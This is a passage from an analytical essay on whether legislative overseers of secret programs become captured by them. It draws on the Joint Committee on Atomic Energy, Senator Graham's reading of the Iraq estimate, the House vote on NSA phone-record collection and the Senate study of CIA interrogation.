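Graham read the classified estimate and voted against the war. WUSF (2007) reported that he said the document had moved him to do so. He told Frontline that he had noticed the Department of Energy's doubts about the tubes. He also recalled Tenet admitting to the committee that no American in Iraq could check any of the 550 suspected weapons sites. The public version of the estimate omitted the classified judgment that Hussein would not use such weapons unless attacked first. Graham was angry about the difference, but secrecy rules prevented him from describing it to voters.

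In this case, access to secrets increased an overseer's doubts, the reverse of what Ellsberg feared. The public saw a confident document, but Graham became more doubtful because he could read the disagreements the agencies had recorded. A classified briefing that contained only the managers' view would not have had the same effect.

But Graham was already skeptical. A general had told him in February 2002 that the military was moving resources from Afghanistan to prepare for Iraq. In September, before the estimate existed, he called Iraq a distraction from the campaign against terrorism, according to Daily Alert's *Focus on Iran and Syria, Not Iraq, Senator Graham Says* (2002). He did not oppose war in general, and was one of only ten Senate Democrats who voted for the Gulf War in 1991 (The Washington Times, 2007). Two days before the 2002 vote, he proposed authorizing force against Hamas,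 Hizballah and other groups as well as Iraq. The Congressional Research Service records that the Senate set his proposal aside by 88 votes to 10. He resisted the administration's framing partly by arguing that other enemies were more dangerous, which made it harder to call him soft.

Others who read the estimate reached different conclusions. Patrick Leahy told The Hill that its findings were enough to make him vote no. Joseph Biden, who said he had read it, voted yes, and Pat Roberts said it had convinced him that Iraq had the weapons. Senators' existing beliefs may have mattered more than reading the document.

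Some of those who had voted yes were eventually blamed. By 2007 reporters were asking presidential candidates whether they had read the estimate, and Barack Obama used Graham's example in a campaign speech that PolitiFact examined in *When a briefing isn't as good as a book*. But in that case everyone could see that the invading army had found no such weapons. When a secret program fails, the public may never find out, so its supporters may never be blamed.

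### When the threat is real

Some threats are as serious as officials claim, and an overseer who supports a program against one of them may simply be right. A committee that treated every alarm as threat inflation would have been wrong about Iraq's nuclear program before 1991, which was more advanced than American intelligence had believed. It would also have been wrong about al-Qaeda in the late 1990s, when, Graham recalled, Tenet "declared war" on the group and few people in the intelligence agencies listened.

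Even the mistaken estimate had some basis. The Senate committee thought it reasonable to suspect that Iraq had kept some of its old chemical and biological weapons. The WMD Commission, which the president appointed to investigate the failure, called it a major one, but also reported that the agencies' defenders asked how anyone could have concluded that Hussein had no weapons when he had used them before and kept obstructing inspectors. Graham himself accepted the claims about chemical and biological weapons.

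A real threat doesn't show that a particular program is the right response to it. The Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb before the campaign for an American hydrogen bomb began, and China is a real competitor in AI, but a committee could accept either fact and still ask whether the proposed project would work. It can also check whether support for a program changes when the threat does. The Cato Institute's chapter argues that fears tend to outlast the dangers that caused them. If a committee approved a program because of an enemy missile and keeps paying for it after the enemy has scrapped the missile, the original threat no longer explains the committee's support.

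## Was the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy captured?

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy is the best-known case of American legislators who oversaw a secret program and came to champion it. From 1946 to 1977 it oversaw nuclear weapons, ships and power stations, and for most of that time it wanted more of all three. Its members had better access to secrets than most overseers get, so a lack of information can't easily explain their enthusiasm.

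### A committee with its own secrets

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created both the committee and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that took over the wartime bomb project. Mazuzan and Walker (1984), in *Controlling the Atom*, describe how the Act made atomic energy a government monopoly, put weapons ahead of peaceful uses and created a category of secrets called "restricted data".

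The committee had nine senators and nine representatives, and no more than five in each group could be from the same party. According to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* (2004), every bill on atomic energy went to this committee, and it could see restricted data that other committees could not. Senator Stuart Symington had served on the Armed Services Committee for eighteen years, but until he joined the Joint Committee in 1971 he didn't know how many atomic weapons the military had or where it kept them.

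The AEC had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and a 1954 law extended that duty to the Department of Defense. The committee averaged about twenty staff, while a 1946 law limited most committees to four professionals and six clerks. From 1951, some AEC decisions had to wait thirty days so that the committee could object. When the House and Senate passed different versions of one of its bills, the committee's own members negotiated the compromise.

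The Act required the committee to study the AEC's work and recommend laws, but not to promote atomic energy. The committee therefore doesn't clearly fall under Posner's exception for bodies that legislators created to serve a particular interest.

### From onlooker to leader

In 1961 Harold Green, a former AEC lawyer, and the political scientist Alan Rosenthal published a detailed study of the committee. They divided its first fifteen years into four periods.

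The committee was fairly passive from 1947 to 1949. In May 1949 Senator Bourke Hickenlooper accused the AEC's chairman, David Lilienthal, of "incredible mismanagement," and the committee held its one highly public investigation of the period. Most members rejected the charge.

In late 1949 the committee began urging a "willing but cautious" AEC to expand. It also defended the agency's budget against the House Appropriations Committee. In one of these fights it had to keep the Senate in session until dawn to win a compromise the AEC could accept.

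From 1955 to 1958 the committee quarreled with the executive branch, especially with Lewis Strauss, who chaired the AEC and also advised President Eisenhower. Strauss withheld some information because he thought his advice to the president should stay confidential. He also preferred to leave building power reactors mainly to private companies, while the committee's Democrats wanted the government to build some. Their 1956 bill would have provided about $400 million for government reactors. It passed the Senate but failed in the House.

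From 1957 the committee used a more effective method, adding projects the executive opposed to the bills that authorized the AEC's construction. In 1958, for example, it added $145 million for a new plutonium reactor at Hanford, in Washington State. Eisenhower objected but signed the bill. One of the reactor's main supporters on the committee was Henry Jackson, a senator from the state.

By the end of 1958 the committee had won. Strauss had left, and his successor, John McCone, got the job only after assuring the committee that he shared its view of how to run the AEC. McCone later sided with the committee even when that meant opposing the president's budget policy.

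Green and Rosenthal wrote that the essence of the committee was its "positive sense of mission". They thought that with ordinary committees in charge, the country would almost certainly have spent much less on atomic energy. If so, the committee championed atomic energy, but that doesn't show whether secrecy, the committee's unusual powers or its members' beliefs led it to do so.

### The hydrogen bomb

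President Truman announced in September 1949 that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. Some American physicists, led by Edward Teller, wanted to respond by building a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. In October, the AEC's scientific advisers, under J. Robert Oppenheimer, recommended against a crash program. No workable design existed, and they feared the weapon would kill civilians on an enormous scale. The AEC's commissioners opposed the program by three to two.

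The Joint Committee's chairman, Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut, disagreed with them. His staff director was William Borden, a 29-year-old lawyer and former bomber pilot who had already published a book warning of surprise nuclear attack. In November 1949 McMahon sent Truman a long letter, which Borden helped write, arguing that catastrophe was almost certain if the Soviet Union got the hydrogen bomb first. On January 31, 1950, Truman announced that work on the bomb would go ahead.

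An observer quoted by the Congressional Research Service reported that the committee was credited with this decision. It probably deserves only part of the credit, because the military chiefs and Strauss, then one of the two commissioners in favor, also pressed for the bomb. But the committee was certainly ahead of the agency's leaders. In September 1951 McMahon proposed raising spending on atomic weapons to about $6 billion a year, several times what the country was spending.

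McMahon had aims beyond enlarging the AEC. In February 1950 he proposed a five-year, $50 billion program of worldwide aid in return for international control of atomic energy. He seems to have believed that the Soviet threat required either a very large arsenal or an agreement as ambitious as this one.

People inside the program did lobby him. The physicists Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez visited him in October 1949 to argue for the hydrogen bomb. What is Nuclear's *Notes on Atoms for Peace and War* records that Teller campaigned in 1952 for a second weapons laboratory, which later became Lawrence Livermore. The committee supported Teller. If anyone captured the committee on this issue, it was scientists who had lost the argument within their own agency.

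Borden came to blame Oppenheimer for slowing the hydrogen bomb. Borden's staff compiled a secret history of the project, and in January 1953 the physicist John Wheeler lost an extract from it on a train. According to the same notes, the extract explained how the weapons worked. Borden left the committee that spring and took a job at Westinghouse, which built reactors for the Navy.

On November 7, 1953, Borden wrote to FBI director J. Edgar Hoover that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. Borden had studied Oppenheimer's security file while working for the committee. Eisenhower cut off Oppenheimer's access to secrets, and Green, who later wrote the committee's history, drafted the AEC's formal charges. A three-man board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, and in June 1954 the AEC's commissioners agreed by four to one. The Department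 of Energy voided that decision in 2022 because the process had been unfair.

Borden wrote the letter as a private citizen, so the committee wasn't responsible for it. But he had learned much of what he used against Oppenheimer through his oversight work. A scientist who loses his government post in an open program can keep criticizing it from outside, but without a clearance, Oppenheimer could no longer read the documents he would have needed to argue about new weapons.

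### Rickover's nuclear navy

Hyman Rickover, the naval officer who led the development of submarine reactors, held posts in both the Navy and the AEC. If his Navy superiors refused him something, he could often pursue it as an AEC official, and the Joint Committee oversaw his AEC work.

Rickover would have had to retire in 1953 because the Navy had twice declined to promote him to admiral, but his supporters in Congress intervened and the Navy gave in. He worked hard to keep legislators' support. In April 1959, for example, the committee held a hearing aboard the *Skipjack*, one of his new submarines. Legislators who go to sea with a program's leader and crew may well come to feel part of the program, and Kwak thinks cultural capture works partly through this sense of belonging.

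When Symington joined the committee, he was shocked by how close it was to the AEC and the Pentagon. According to a 1973 press account quoted by the Congressional Research Service, he was disturbed by Rickover's "most unbelievable influence" within the committee and by Rickover's multibillion-dollar programs for nuclear submarines and ships. The committee's staff also seemed closely allied with the Navy's supporters of nuclear submarines.

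Rickover is a better candidate for captor than the AEC as a whole. He worked to get the committee's support and benefited from it. But Carpenter and Moss would also require proof that he moved the committee away from the public interest, and nuclear submarines did what he had promised. They could stay underwater for weeks, which made them very hard to find.

A critic could make a stronger case about surface ships, which gained less from nuclear power. The aircraft carrier *Enterprise*, which entered service in 1961, cost about $451 million. In 1963 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara chose ordinary engines for the next carrier because he didn't think nuclear power was worth the extra cost. The committee held hearings and urged him to reconsider, but he refused. To establish capture, the critic would have to show that McNamara was right about the cost and that the committee would have agreed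 with him without Rickover's efforts.

### The nuclear-powered aircraft

The Air Force began work in 1946 on a nuclear-powered bomber that could fly for days without refueling. The AEC later joined the project. The main difficulty was that enough shielding to protect the crew from radiation made the aircraft very heavy. From 1955 to 1957 a modified bomber made 47 flights with a working reactor on board, but the plane flew on ordinary engines.

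Officials in the Eisenhower administration tried several times to cut the project back. Melvin Price, an Illinois Democrat who chaired the committee's research subcommittee, wanted to speed it up. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, he urged Eisenhower to get a nuclear aircraft into the air early. Eisenhower declined, but the research continued. In December 1958 the magazine *Aviation Week* reported that the Soviet Union was already testing a nuclear-powered bomber. The report was false, but it gave supporters of the American project another argument for urgency.

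President Kennedy canceled the project on March 28, 1961. He told Congress that it had taken nearly fifteen years and about $1 billion, and that a militarily useful aircraft was still a remote possibility. By then long-range missiles could do much of what the bomber was meant to do.

It is much easier to argue in this case that the committee's support cost the public something. The project might have been a sensible gamble in 1950, when nobody knew how quickly missiles would improve, but the committee's support is harder to defend after 1957, when missiles were advancing quickly and the shielding problem remained.

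Local spending could explain some of that support. POWER's *Too Dumb to Meter, Part 3*, a chapter from a book very critical of the nuclear program, describes a committee that took great care to bring AEC money to its members' states. General Electric and Pratt & Whitney did most of the work on the aircraft's engines in Ohio and Connecticut. The committee's membership lists for 1959 and 1960 include nobody from either state, but they do include members from Idaho, Tennessee and Georgia, which had test or research sites. Price, the project's leading champion, represented East St. Louis, far from the main engine plants. To support a claim of economic capture, a critic would need evidence about what the contractors did for Price.

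### Who was leading whom?

The case that the program captured the committee depends largely on close personal ties between the two. James Ramey, an AEC lawyer who had worked with Rickover on the *Nautilus* contract, became the committee's executive director in 1956 and an AEC commissioner in the 1960s. Chet Holifield, who chaired the committee several times, lobbied for General Electric after leaving Congress, according to POWER. When a president wanted to end a failing project, the AEC would ask the committee to protect the project.

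But the committee often fought the agency's leaders even when they had clear aims, which is when a captured committee should be most obliging. It pressed for the hydrogen bomb after most of the commissioners had opposed a crash program. It also fought Strauss for years and refused to let him withhold information.

The committee even challenged the AEC on safety. In 1956 the AEC's own safety advisers doubted that the agency knew enough to approve a new type of reactor near Detroit. The AEC approved construction anyway and at first kept the advisers' report from the committee. The committee's chairman, Senator Clinton Anderson of New Mexico, objected strongly. The next year the committee wrote a law that required the AEC to publish such reports on power reactors and hold public hearings before licensing them. Anderson's feud with Strauss may have partly motivated him, but the law gave outsiders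 information and a forum that they later used against the AEC.

The opposite explanation is that the committee captured the agency. One account quoted by the Congressional Research Service describes the AEC as reduced to "an operating board under the policy guidance of Congress". In 1960 Craig Hosmer, a Republican member of the committee, complained that nobody was quite sure which decisions belonged to the committee and which to the AEC.

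A committee that tells an agency what to do isn't captured in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because the agency hasn't turned it away from the public interest. Congress has every right to direct an agency, but doing so still weakens oversight. If a committee demands a reactor in 1958 and the reactor runs over budget in 1962, the committee's members have to investigate their own decision. They are in much the same position as a legislator whom a program's managers have co-opted, though they chose to take on the responsibility.

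The arrangement also had limits. In 1973 the AEC's new chair, Dixy Lee Ray, reorganized its staff without the committee's approval. Some committee members were annoyed and others admired her for it. Because they were divided, she got her way.

Most of the record fits the explanation that people who already believed in atomic energy ran both the committee and the AEC. Members could join the committee without giving up any other assignment, and they could stay as long as they liked. Holifield and Price both served from 1946 until the mid-1970s. The committee's quarrels with the AEC were mostly about how fast to go or who should build the reactors. According to POWER, when members were angry with the agency, they usually thought it was moving too slowly.

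Belief and capture are hard to separate in people who served for decades. Borden clearly held his views before he joined the staff. Others may have become more enthusiastic through years of contact with Rickover and the laboratories. Joining the committee didn't convert Symington, but he already had a long career in defense, including three years as the first Secretary of the Air Force, and was probably harder to impress than a new congressman. The record doesn't prove that the AEC captured the committee, but it suggests that a committee whose members believe in a program can fail to question it, just as a captured committee would.

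### What secrecy can explain

The committee was most passive in its first three years, when the government controlled nearly everything about atomic energy and published very little. If secrecy alone turned overseers into promoters, the committee should have been most enthusiastic then. Its behavior changed right after the Soviet test, which suggests that a foreign threat did more than secrecy to make it an active promoter.

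The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allows another comparison, because it let private companies build and own reactors and opened much of civilian nuclear power to public view. The committee kept promoting civilian nuclear power after the change. In 1957 Congress passed the Price–Anderson Act, named after two of the committee's members, to help companies that couldn't get enough insurance against a reactor accident. Private insurers would cover $60 million per accident and the government would add up to $500 million, capping the total at $560 million. An AEC study published that year estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage, although it considered such an accident extremely unlikely.

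The committee therefore championed an open program as well as secret ones. Comparing them comes close to testing the effect of secrecy, since many of the same overseers dealt with the same agency on both kinds of program. The comparison is imperfect because members had formed their habits and friendships when nearly everything was secret, and because the AEC kept some civilian information to itself. In 1965 its scientists updated the accident study and found that an accident at a much larger reactor could kill as many as 45,000 people. The agency told the committee in general terms that the damage could be greater than in the 1957 study, but it didn't release the new work until 1973.

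Secrecy may have affected the rest of Congress more than the committee's own members. Green and Rosenthal observed that few other legislators knew much about atomic energy or cared about it. The House and Senate usually received a single bill that the committee and the executive had already negotiated in private. In 1974 Symington introduced a bill requiring the committee to report to Congress on nuclear matters. The Office of Management and Budget's *Enrolled Bill S. 3802* (1974) notes that many members felt poorly informed, even though the committee already published numerous unclassified reports. The AEC saw little need for another report. The committee approved the bill unanimously, and it became law that December.

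On this evidence, secrecy made the committee's enthusiasm harder to challenge but didn't create it. A skeptical senator on another committee couldn't argue about how many bombs the country needed if he didn't know how many it had, though he could argue about the price of a reactor once the AEC had published it.

### How the committee lost control

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones used nuclear power as a leading example of what they call a policy monopoly, in which a small group of institutions controls decisions on a subject and the subject's favorable public image discourages others from interfering. Atomic power's image as cheap, clean and modern helped keep decisions with the AEC, the industry and the Joint Committee.

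To see how that monopoly ended, Baumgartner and Jones classified magazine articles and congressional hearings on nuclear power as favorable or critical. Coverage was mostly favorable at first, but by the end of the 1960s critical articles had begun to outnumber favorable ones. Hearings then became more critical and spread to committees that had previously had little to do with nuclear power. Bad publicity gave other legislators a reason to hold hearings, which produced more bad publicity. Hudson's *Subsystem collapse* reproduces a passage from their 1991 article in which they use that term for changes that let in interests not generally supportive of the industry.

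This began about a decade before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson 2022) describes how critics gained a say in nuclear policy. In 1971, opponents of a nuclear plant at Calvert Cliffs, Maryland, won a lawsuit that forced the AEC to prepare its own environmental studies. The agency's new chairman, James Schlesinger, chose not to appeal and told the industry that the AEC would not fight the industry's political battles.

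In 1972 the AEC opened hearings on the systems that cool a reactor in an accident, after criticism from the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group of outside experts. The hearings produced more than 20,000 pages of testimony, along with accusations that the agency had suppressed doubts among its own engineers. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* records that Daniel Ford, one of the critics, testified that he had been surprised to find engineers at two government nuclear sites who shared his concerns. The Joint Committee had a legal right to know everything the AEC was doing, but outsiders brought this disagreement into the open.

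Benson also measured how long the AEC took to approve construction of a reactor. The average was 14 months before the Calvert Cliffs decision, 40 months for applications already under review when the court ruled, and 33 months for later ones. Reviews had begun to lengthen in the late 1960s, so the court can't have caused the whole increase.

Benson then checked whether reactors that had longer reviews were safer. A 1 percent increase in the time needed to get an operating license was associated with a 0.4 percent fall in the expected number of reported low-level safety incidents each month. If that relationship held for larger increases, doubling the review time would correspond to about 24 percent fewer incidents. Benson warns that his data don't establish cause and effect, and delays also cost money. Still, his results are some evidence that reactors had needed more scrutiny than the committee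 and the AEC had given them.

The committee's rivals in Congress then took over its work. In October 1974 the House gave its Interior Committee oversight of civilian nuclear energy. The same month, President Ford signed a law abolishing the AEC and dividing its work between a safety regulator and a research agency. A book quoted by Atomic Insights says it had first been necessary to "disarm" the Joint Committee, which had often resisted reorganizations that might slow atomic development. It adds that supporters of competing energy sources had joined the critics. Their role was much like that of the barge lines that had complained about the Interstate Commerce Commission.

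In 1976 Common Cause, a citizens' group that campaigned for open government, published *Stacking the Deck*, a 38-page attack that portrayed the committee as a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". Several longtime members retired or lost their seats that year. In January 1977 the House stripped the committee of its power over legislation, and both chambers formally abolished it in August.

Outsiders broke the committee's monopoly through civilian nuclear power, where they could read documents, testify and sue. They had no comparable access to weapons design or naval reactors, and Rickover stayed in charge of the Navy's reactors until 1982. But access wasn't enough, because outsiders also needed a reason to object. The first sustained public opposition came more than a decade after the 1954 Act, and in the meantime the committee kept championing a largely open industry.

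### A model in 2004

The commission that investigated the September 11 attacks offered two possible remedies for Congress's weak oversight of intelligence in its 2004 report. Congress could create a joint intelligence committee modeled on the atomic energy committee, or each chamber could give a single committee power over both intelligence policy and spending. In Roll Call's *Panel That Folded in 1977 Is Suddenly Hot Again*, a commission spokesman praised the old committee's prestige and power, but a senior Republican Senate aide said a joint committee would weaken oversight.

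Congress didn't create a joint intelligence committee. The Congressional Research Service doubted that such a committee could have reproduced the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, because the Supreme Court had struck down the kind of veto the old committee used and far more legislators were interested in intelligence than had ever been interested in reactors. It also noted that the two intelligence committees already had the same legal right to information as the old committee.

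## Do the congressional intelligence committees show capture or agreement?

The two intelligence committees began work just as Congress was dismantling the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Their members have usually supported the agencies they oversee. The agencies may have captured them, or the members may have concluded from the evidence that the programs were worthwhile.

### Why a supportive vote proves little

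A captured committee and a persuaded one both vote yes. Suppose a captured committee would support a program 95 percent of the time, and one that honestly agreed with the agency would support it 90 percent of the time. An observer starts out thinking there is a 30 percent chance that the committee is captured. After a supportive vote, the chance becomes

0.3 × 0.95 / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.90) = 0.31

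The table applies the same formula to other events. All the numbers are invented.

| What the committee does | Chance if captured | Chance if it honestly agrees | Chance of capture afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for the program | 95% | 90% | 31% |
| Votes against the program | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| Excuses managers who hid a failure from it | 60% | 10% | 72% |
| Punishes managers who hid a failure from it | 40% | 90% | 16% |

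Ten supportive votes in a row would raise the estimate only to about 42 percent. Even that is too high, because the calculation assumes each vote is independent evidence, and a member who backed a program last year will usually back it this year for the same reason.

The committee's reaction to a hidden failure is much better evidence. An overseer who sincerely thinks a satellite is worth building should be angry to learn that its managers hid a fault, while a captured one is more likely to excuse them.

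### Members who agreed before they joined

Committee members may also have favored the programs before their first briefing. In a well-known 1988 paper, Barry Weingast and William Marshall argued that legislators want to trade votes but have trouble enforcing the trades. If a congressman from Kansas votes for a colleague's harbor this year in return for a vote on wheat next year, the colleague may break his promise once he has the harbor. Committees solve this problem by giving each group of legislators lasting control over the subject it cares about most. The Kansan joins the Agriculture Committee, which can block changes to wheat policy, and leaves harbors to someone else. On this account, members already support their committee's programs when they join.

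The political scientist Keith Krehbiel doubted that most committees are unrepresentative of their chamber. In 1990 he compared interest groups' ratings of committee members with their ratings of the whole chamber, and found few committees that clearly differed from the chamber. He argued that a legislature relies on its committees for expert advice and can't easily trust advice from enthusiasts.

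Party leaders pick the members of the intelligence committees. Speaker John Boehner, for example, named the House committee's Republicans in February 2013 (Liang, 2013, *GOP Intel*). A leader who wants to protect the agencies can choose people who already agree with him. The committee could then be friendly to them even if the agencies did nothing to win it over.

Committees that work mostly in public also promote the programs they oversee. In September 2021 the House Armed Services Committee voted 42 to 17 to add about $24 billion to President Biden's defense budget. In 2008 Congress overrode President Bush's veto of a farm bill that the agriculture committees had helped write. Secrecy explains neither vote, so a critic of the intelligence committees can blame secrecy only for enthusiasm greater than public committees show and greater than the members had before they joined.

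### Phone records before Snowden

The disclosures of June 2013 allow a partial test, because they let the public argue about a program that the intelligence committees had supported in secret. Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the government obtain business records relevant to an authorized investigation. From 2006, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, let the NSA use Section 215 to collect the records of most Americans' phone calls in bulk. The records included the numbers, dates and lengths of calls, but not their content.

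In a letter in the Congressional Record's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2014* (2013), the Justice Department argued that the whole collection was legally relevant because the NSA could find the few calls linked to terrorists only by searching a very large collection. In 2012 the agency searched it using fewer than 300 phone numbers or other identifiers.

According to the letter, officials gave the intelligence committees a classified paper explaining the bulk collection in December 2009, and the department understood that both committees had let all members read it before Congress renewed section 215 in February 2010. The committees received an updated version in February 2011, before another renewal. Justin Amash later said that the House committee did not share this version with other members. If so, many representatives first elected in 2010 voted without the paper that explained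 how the government was using the law.

Two members of the Senate committee, Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, opposed the NSA's collection of phone records. In May 2011 they warned other senators that the government had secretly interpreted the law in a way that would anger the public, but they couldn't say what the interpretation was. At an open hearing in March 2013, Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered that it did not, at least not wittingly. Committee members who knew about the phone records knew this was wrong, but none of them corrected him in public. Even Wyden stayed silent, because correcting Clapper would have disclosed a secret, so silence alone doesn't show that a member was captured.

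### How the committee voted on the Amash amendment

The amendment that the House rejected in July 2013 would have stopped the NSA from using section 215 to collect the records of people who weren't under investigation. LegBranch analyzed the vote but did not test whether sitting on the House Intelligence Committee made a difference. The table tests this by comparing the roll call with the membership list in the committee's *Annual Report on the Activity of the Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence* (2013).

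| Group | For the amendment | Against | Share in favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee Republicans | 0 | 12 | 0% |
| Other Republicans | 94 | 122 | 44% |
| Committee Democrats | 2 | 7 | 22% |
| Other Democrats | 109 | 76 | 59% |

The committee opposed the amendment by 19 to 2, while the rest of the House supported it by 203 to 198. Without the committee members' votes, the amendment would have passed. Chance is a poor explanation for the gap, since 21 members drawn at random from those who voted would include two or fewer supporters less than once in 5,000 draws. Party doesn't explain it either, because the gap appears in both parties.

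Mike Rogers, the committee's chairman, told the House that "those who know it best support the program". Mac Thornberry, another member, said that the committee received a report even when an analyst accidentally typed a 2 instead of a 3, and that members could sit beside the analysts and watch them work. If Rogers was right, the committee's members supported the program because they had learned something about it that other legislators hadn't.

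The votes of two other committees cast some doubt on this. According to the Justice Department, officials had briefed the Judiciary Committee on the program's classified details many times, yet its members supported the amendment by roughly two to one. Jim Sensenbrenner, the principal author of the Patriot Act and a former chairman of the committee, spoke in favor of it. But the Judiciary Committee may have learned less than the Intelligence Committee. Zoe Lofgren, a member, complained that the annual report the committee received on section 215 was eight sentences long. The Judiciary Committee also tends to attract legislators who care about constitutional rights.

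Members of the Armed Services Committee opposed the amendment by roughly two to one, about halfway between the rest of the House and the Intelligence Committee. Sympathy with defense probably explains part of the Intelligence Committee's vote. The party leaders' choice of its members may explain more of it. Roll Call's *Amash NSA Push Falls Just Short After Spirited Debate* (2013) lists Boehner and the Democratic leader, Nancy Pelosi, among those who voted no.

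Jan Schakowsky's vote is harder to explain by selection. She was one of the most liberal members of the House, and liberals tended to support the amendment, but she sat on the Intelligence Committee and voted no. A roll call can't show whether she might have learned something that changed her mind or absorbed the agency's outlook.

Mike Pompeo, also on the committee, offered his own amendment, which passed 409 to 12. It prohibited the NSA from using section 215 to store the contents of Americans' communications, which the agency said it wasn't doing. Lofgren called it a fig leaf. It let members vote for privacy without restricting the program in dispute.

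### What disclosure changed

When the program was disclosed, most legislators learned what it did, and voters began paying attention to it. Committee members already knew what it did, so only the attention was new to them. If they had supported the program mainly because no one was watching, they should have backed away once voters were watching. Almost none did. They may have sincerely believed in it, but they would also have found it awkward to condemn a program they had approved for years.

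Rogers told the House that the phone records and another program had together stopped 54 terrorist attacks. That October the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, acknowledged that the phone records had been essential in at most one or two of these cases. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency with access to classified files, reported in January 2014 that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation.

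Rogers's figure is better evidence of information capture than the committee's votes are. The chairman had repeated an impressive number from the agency, though it had little bearing on the program under debate. He may not have known this, or he may have found the number useful.

The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence met often about the NSA in 2013. Its *2013 Year End Report* (2013) lists 35 hearings or briefings for members on NSA programs and 84 briefings and oversight meetings for staff. The House also referred 20 bills and resolutions about the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to the committee in 2013, but the committee sent none of them to the full House that year. Weingast and Marshall would have expected this, since blocking unwelcome bills is a large part of a committee's power. In October 2013 the Senate committee voted 11 to 4 to approve a bill that would have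 kept bulk collection with new restrictions.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Fractured Consensus Seen in House Vote on Surveillance* doubted that any intelligence program could continue for long with 49 percent of the House against it, but this one lasted about two more years. In March 2014 Rogers and the committee's senior Democrat proposed ending the NSA's bulk collection of phone records, the same week that President Obama announced a similar plan. In May the committee approved a version of the USA FREEDOM Act without dissent. A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that section 215 had never authorized the program. The Act then passed the House by 338 to 88 and the Senate by 67 to 32. Under the Act, phone companies would keep the records, and the government would have to request those connected to a specific person, account or device.

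The policy therefore did not survive public debate, which supports the criticism that the committees had backed something the public didn't want. It doesn't prove that the NSA had captured them. Presidents of both parties and a series of judges had also approved the program. The House committee's leaders gave it up at about the same time as the president did, which looks more like deference to the White House than loyalty to the NSA.

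### The Senate's study of CIA interrogation

The Senate committee's investigation of CIA detention and interrogation is the main evidence against capture. After the September 11 attacks, the CIA held suspected terrorists in secret prisons and used methods such as waterboarding and prolonged sleep deprivation. It told the committee's two leaders about the methods in September 2002, after it had already used them. It didn't brief the other members until September 6, 2006, hours before President Bush announced the program's existence.

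In December 2007 *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations. The Senate committee had its staff read the CIA's written records of those sessions, and their findings led the committee to vote 14 to 1 in March 2009 to investigate the whole interrogation program. Republicans mostly stopped cooperating within months, after the Justice Department expanded a criminal inquiry that they thought would keep CIA officers from testifying.

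The staff worked for more than three years at a CIA site, on computers the CIA provided, and had access to over six million pages of documents. The committee approved the report in December 2012 by 9 votes to 6, with one Republican in favor. In April 2014 it voted 11 to 3 to release the summary, and that December it published about 500 pages. The full report, of more than 6,700 pages, remained classified.

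The committee concluded that the harsh methods were not an effective way to get information and that the CIA had misled the White House and Congress about their results. The CIA and most of the committee's Republicans disputed these findings. Slick (2018), a former CIA officer who had worked in Bush's White House, recalls in *Quis Custodiet Ipsos Custodes* that the committee split along party lines and could agree on neither the facts nor the lessons.

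During the investigation the staff obtained an internal CIA review that they said supported many of their criticisms. In January 2014 CIA employees searched the committee's part of the computer network to find out how the staff had got it. A CIA lawyer also asked the Justice Department to consider criminal charges against the staff. In March the committee's chairman, Dianne Feinstein, denounced the search in the Senate, and CIA director John Brennan denied any wrongdoing. In July the agency's inspector general found that five employees had improperly accessed the committee's files, and Brennan apologized. A CIA review board later recommended no punishment, and the Justice Department prosecuted neither side.

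The Senate Intelligence Committee investigated the CIA's interrogation program for five years and published the results over the agency's objections, which suggests that the agency did not control it. But Obama had already ended the program in January 2009, so the committee's members didn't have to give up something they thought the country needed. The study led to no prosecutions, but it helped produce a 2015 law that limited all government agencies to the interrogation methods in an Army manual. The Senate had supported that limit by 78 votes to 21.

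### Why Feinstein defended one agency and fought another

In June 2013 Senator Dianne Feinstein, the Democratic chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, defended the NSA's phone records program as protecting America and called Snowden's leak an act of treason. Nine months later she accused the CIA of possibly violating the Constitution by searching computers her committee was using to investigate the agency's interrogations of detainees. A simple theory of capture doesn't predict this difference, because both agencies briefed her in secret, belonged to the same intelligence community, and claimed to be preventing terrorism. Party loyalty doesn't fully explain it either. The interrogations took place under a Republican president, but a Democratic president had appointed the CIA director she fought with over the search.

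One important difference is that the NSA had told Feinstein's committee about the phone records, while the CIA had misled the committee and then searched its files. When she learned in October 2013 that the NSA had been listening in on the leaders of allied countries, she criticized it too and complained that it had not properly informed the committee.

Other overseers have reacted the same way. In the Reagan years the CIA's director left the Senate committee with the impression that the agency had not mined Nicaragua's harbors. According to the Honolulu Advertiser, the committee's chairman, Barry Goldwater, had paid little attention until then, but he was furious when he learned of the mining and watched the CIA more closely afterwards. In 2006 Peter Hoekstra, the Republican chairman of the House committee, complained in a letter to President Bush that the administration had not told the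 committee about some programs. *And Congress Shall Know the Truth* (Grossman and Simon 2008) reports that the administration responded by arranging a meeting with the CIA's director. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had also fought Lewis Strauss over information while championing nearly everything his agency built.

These reactions count against capture by the test in the invented example, since the overseers punished concealment instead of excusing it. But they were defending Congress's right to know, which a program's supporters can do without giving anything up. A manager who tells the committee everything and flatters its members might never provoke them, even if his program is bad.

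### Ostriches and cheerleaders

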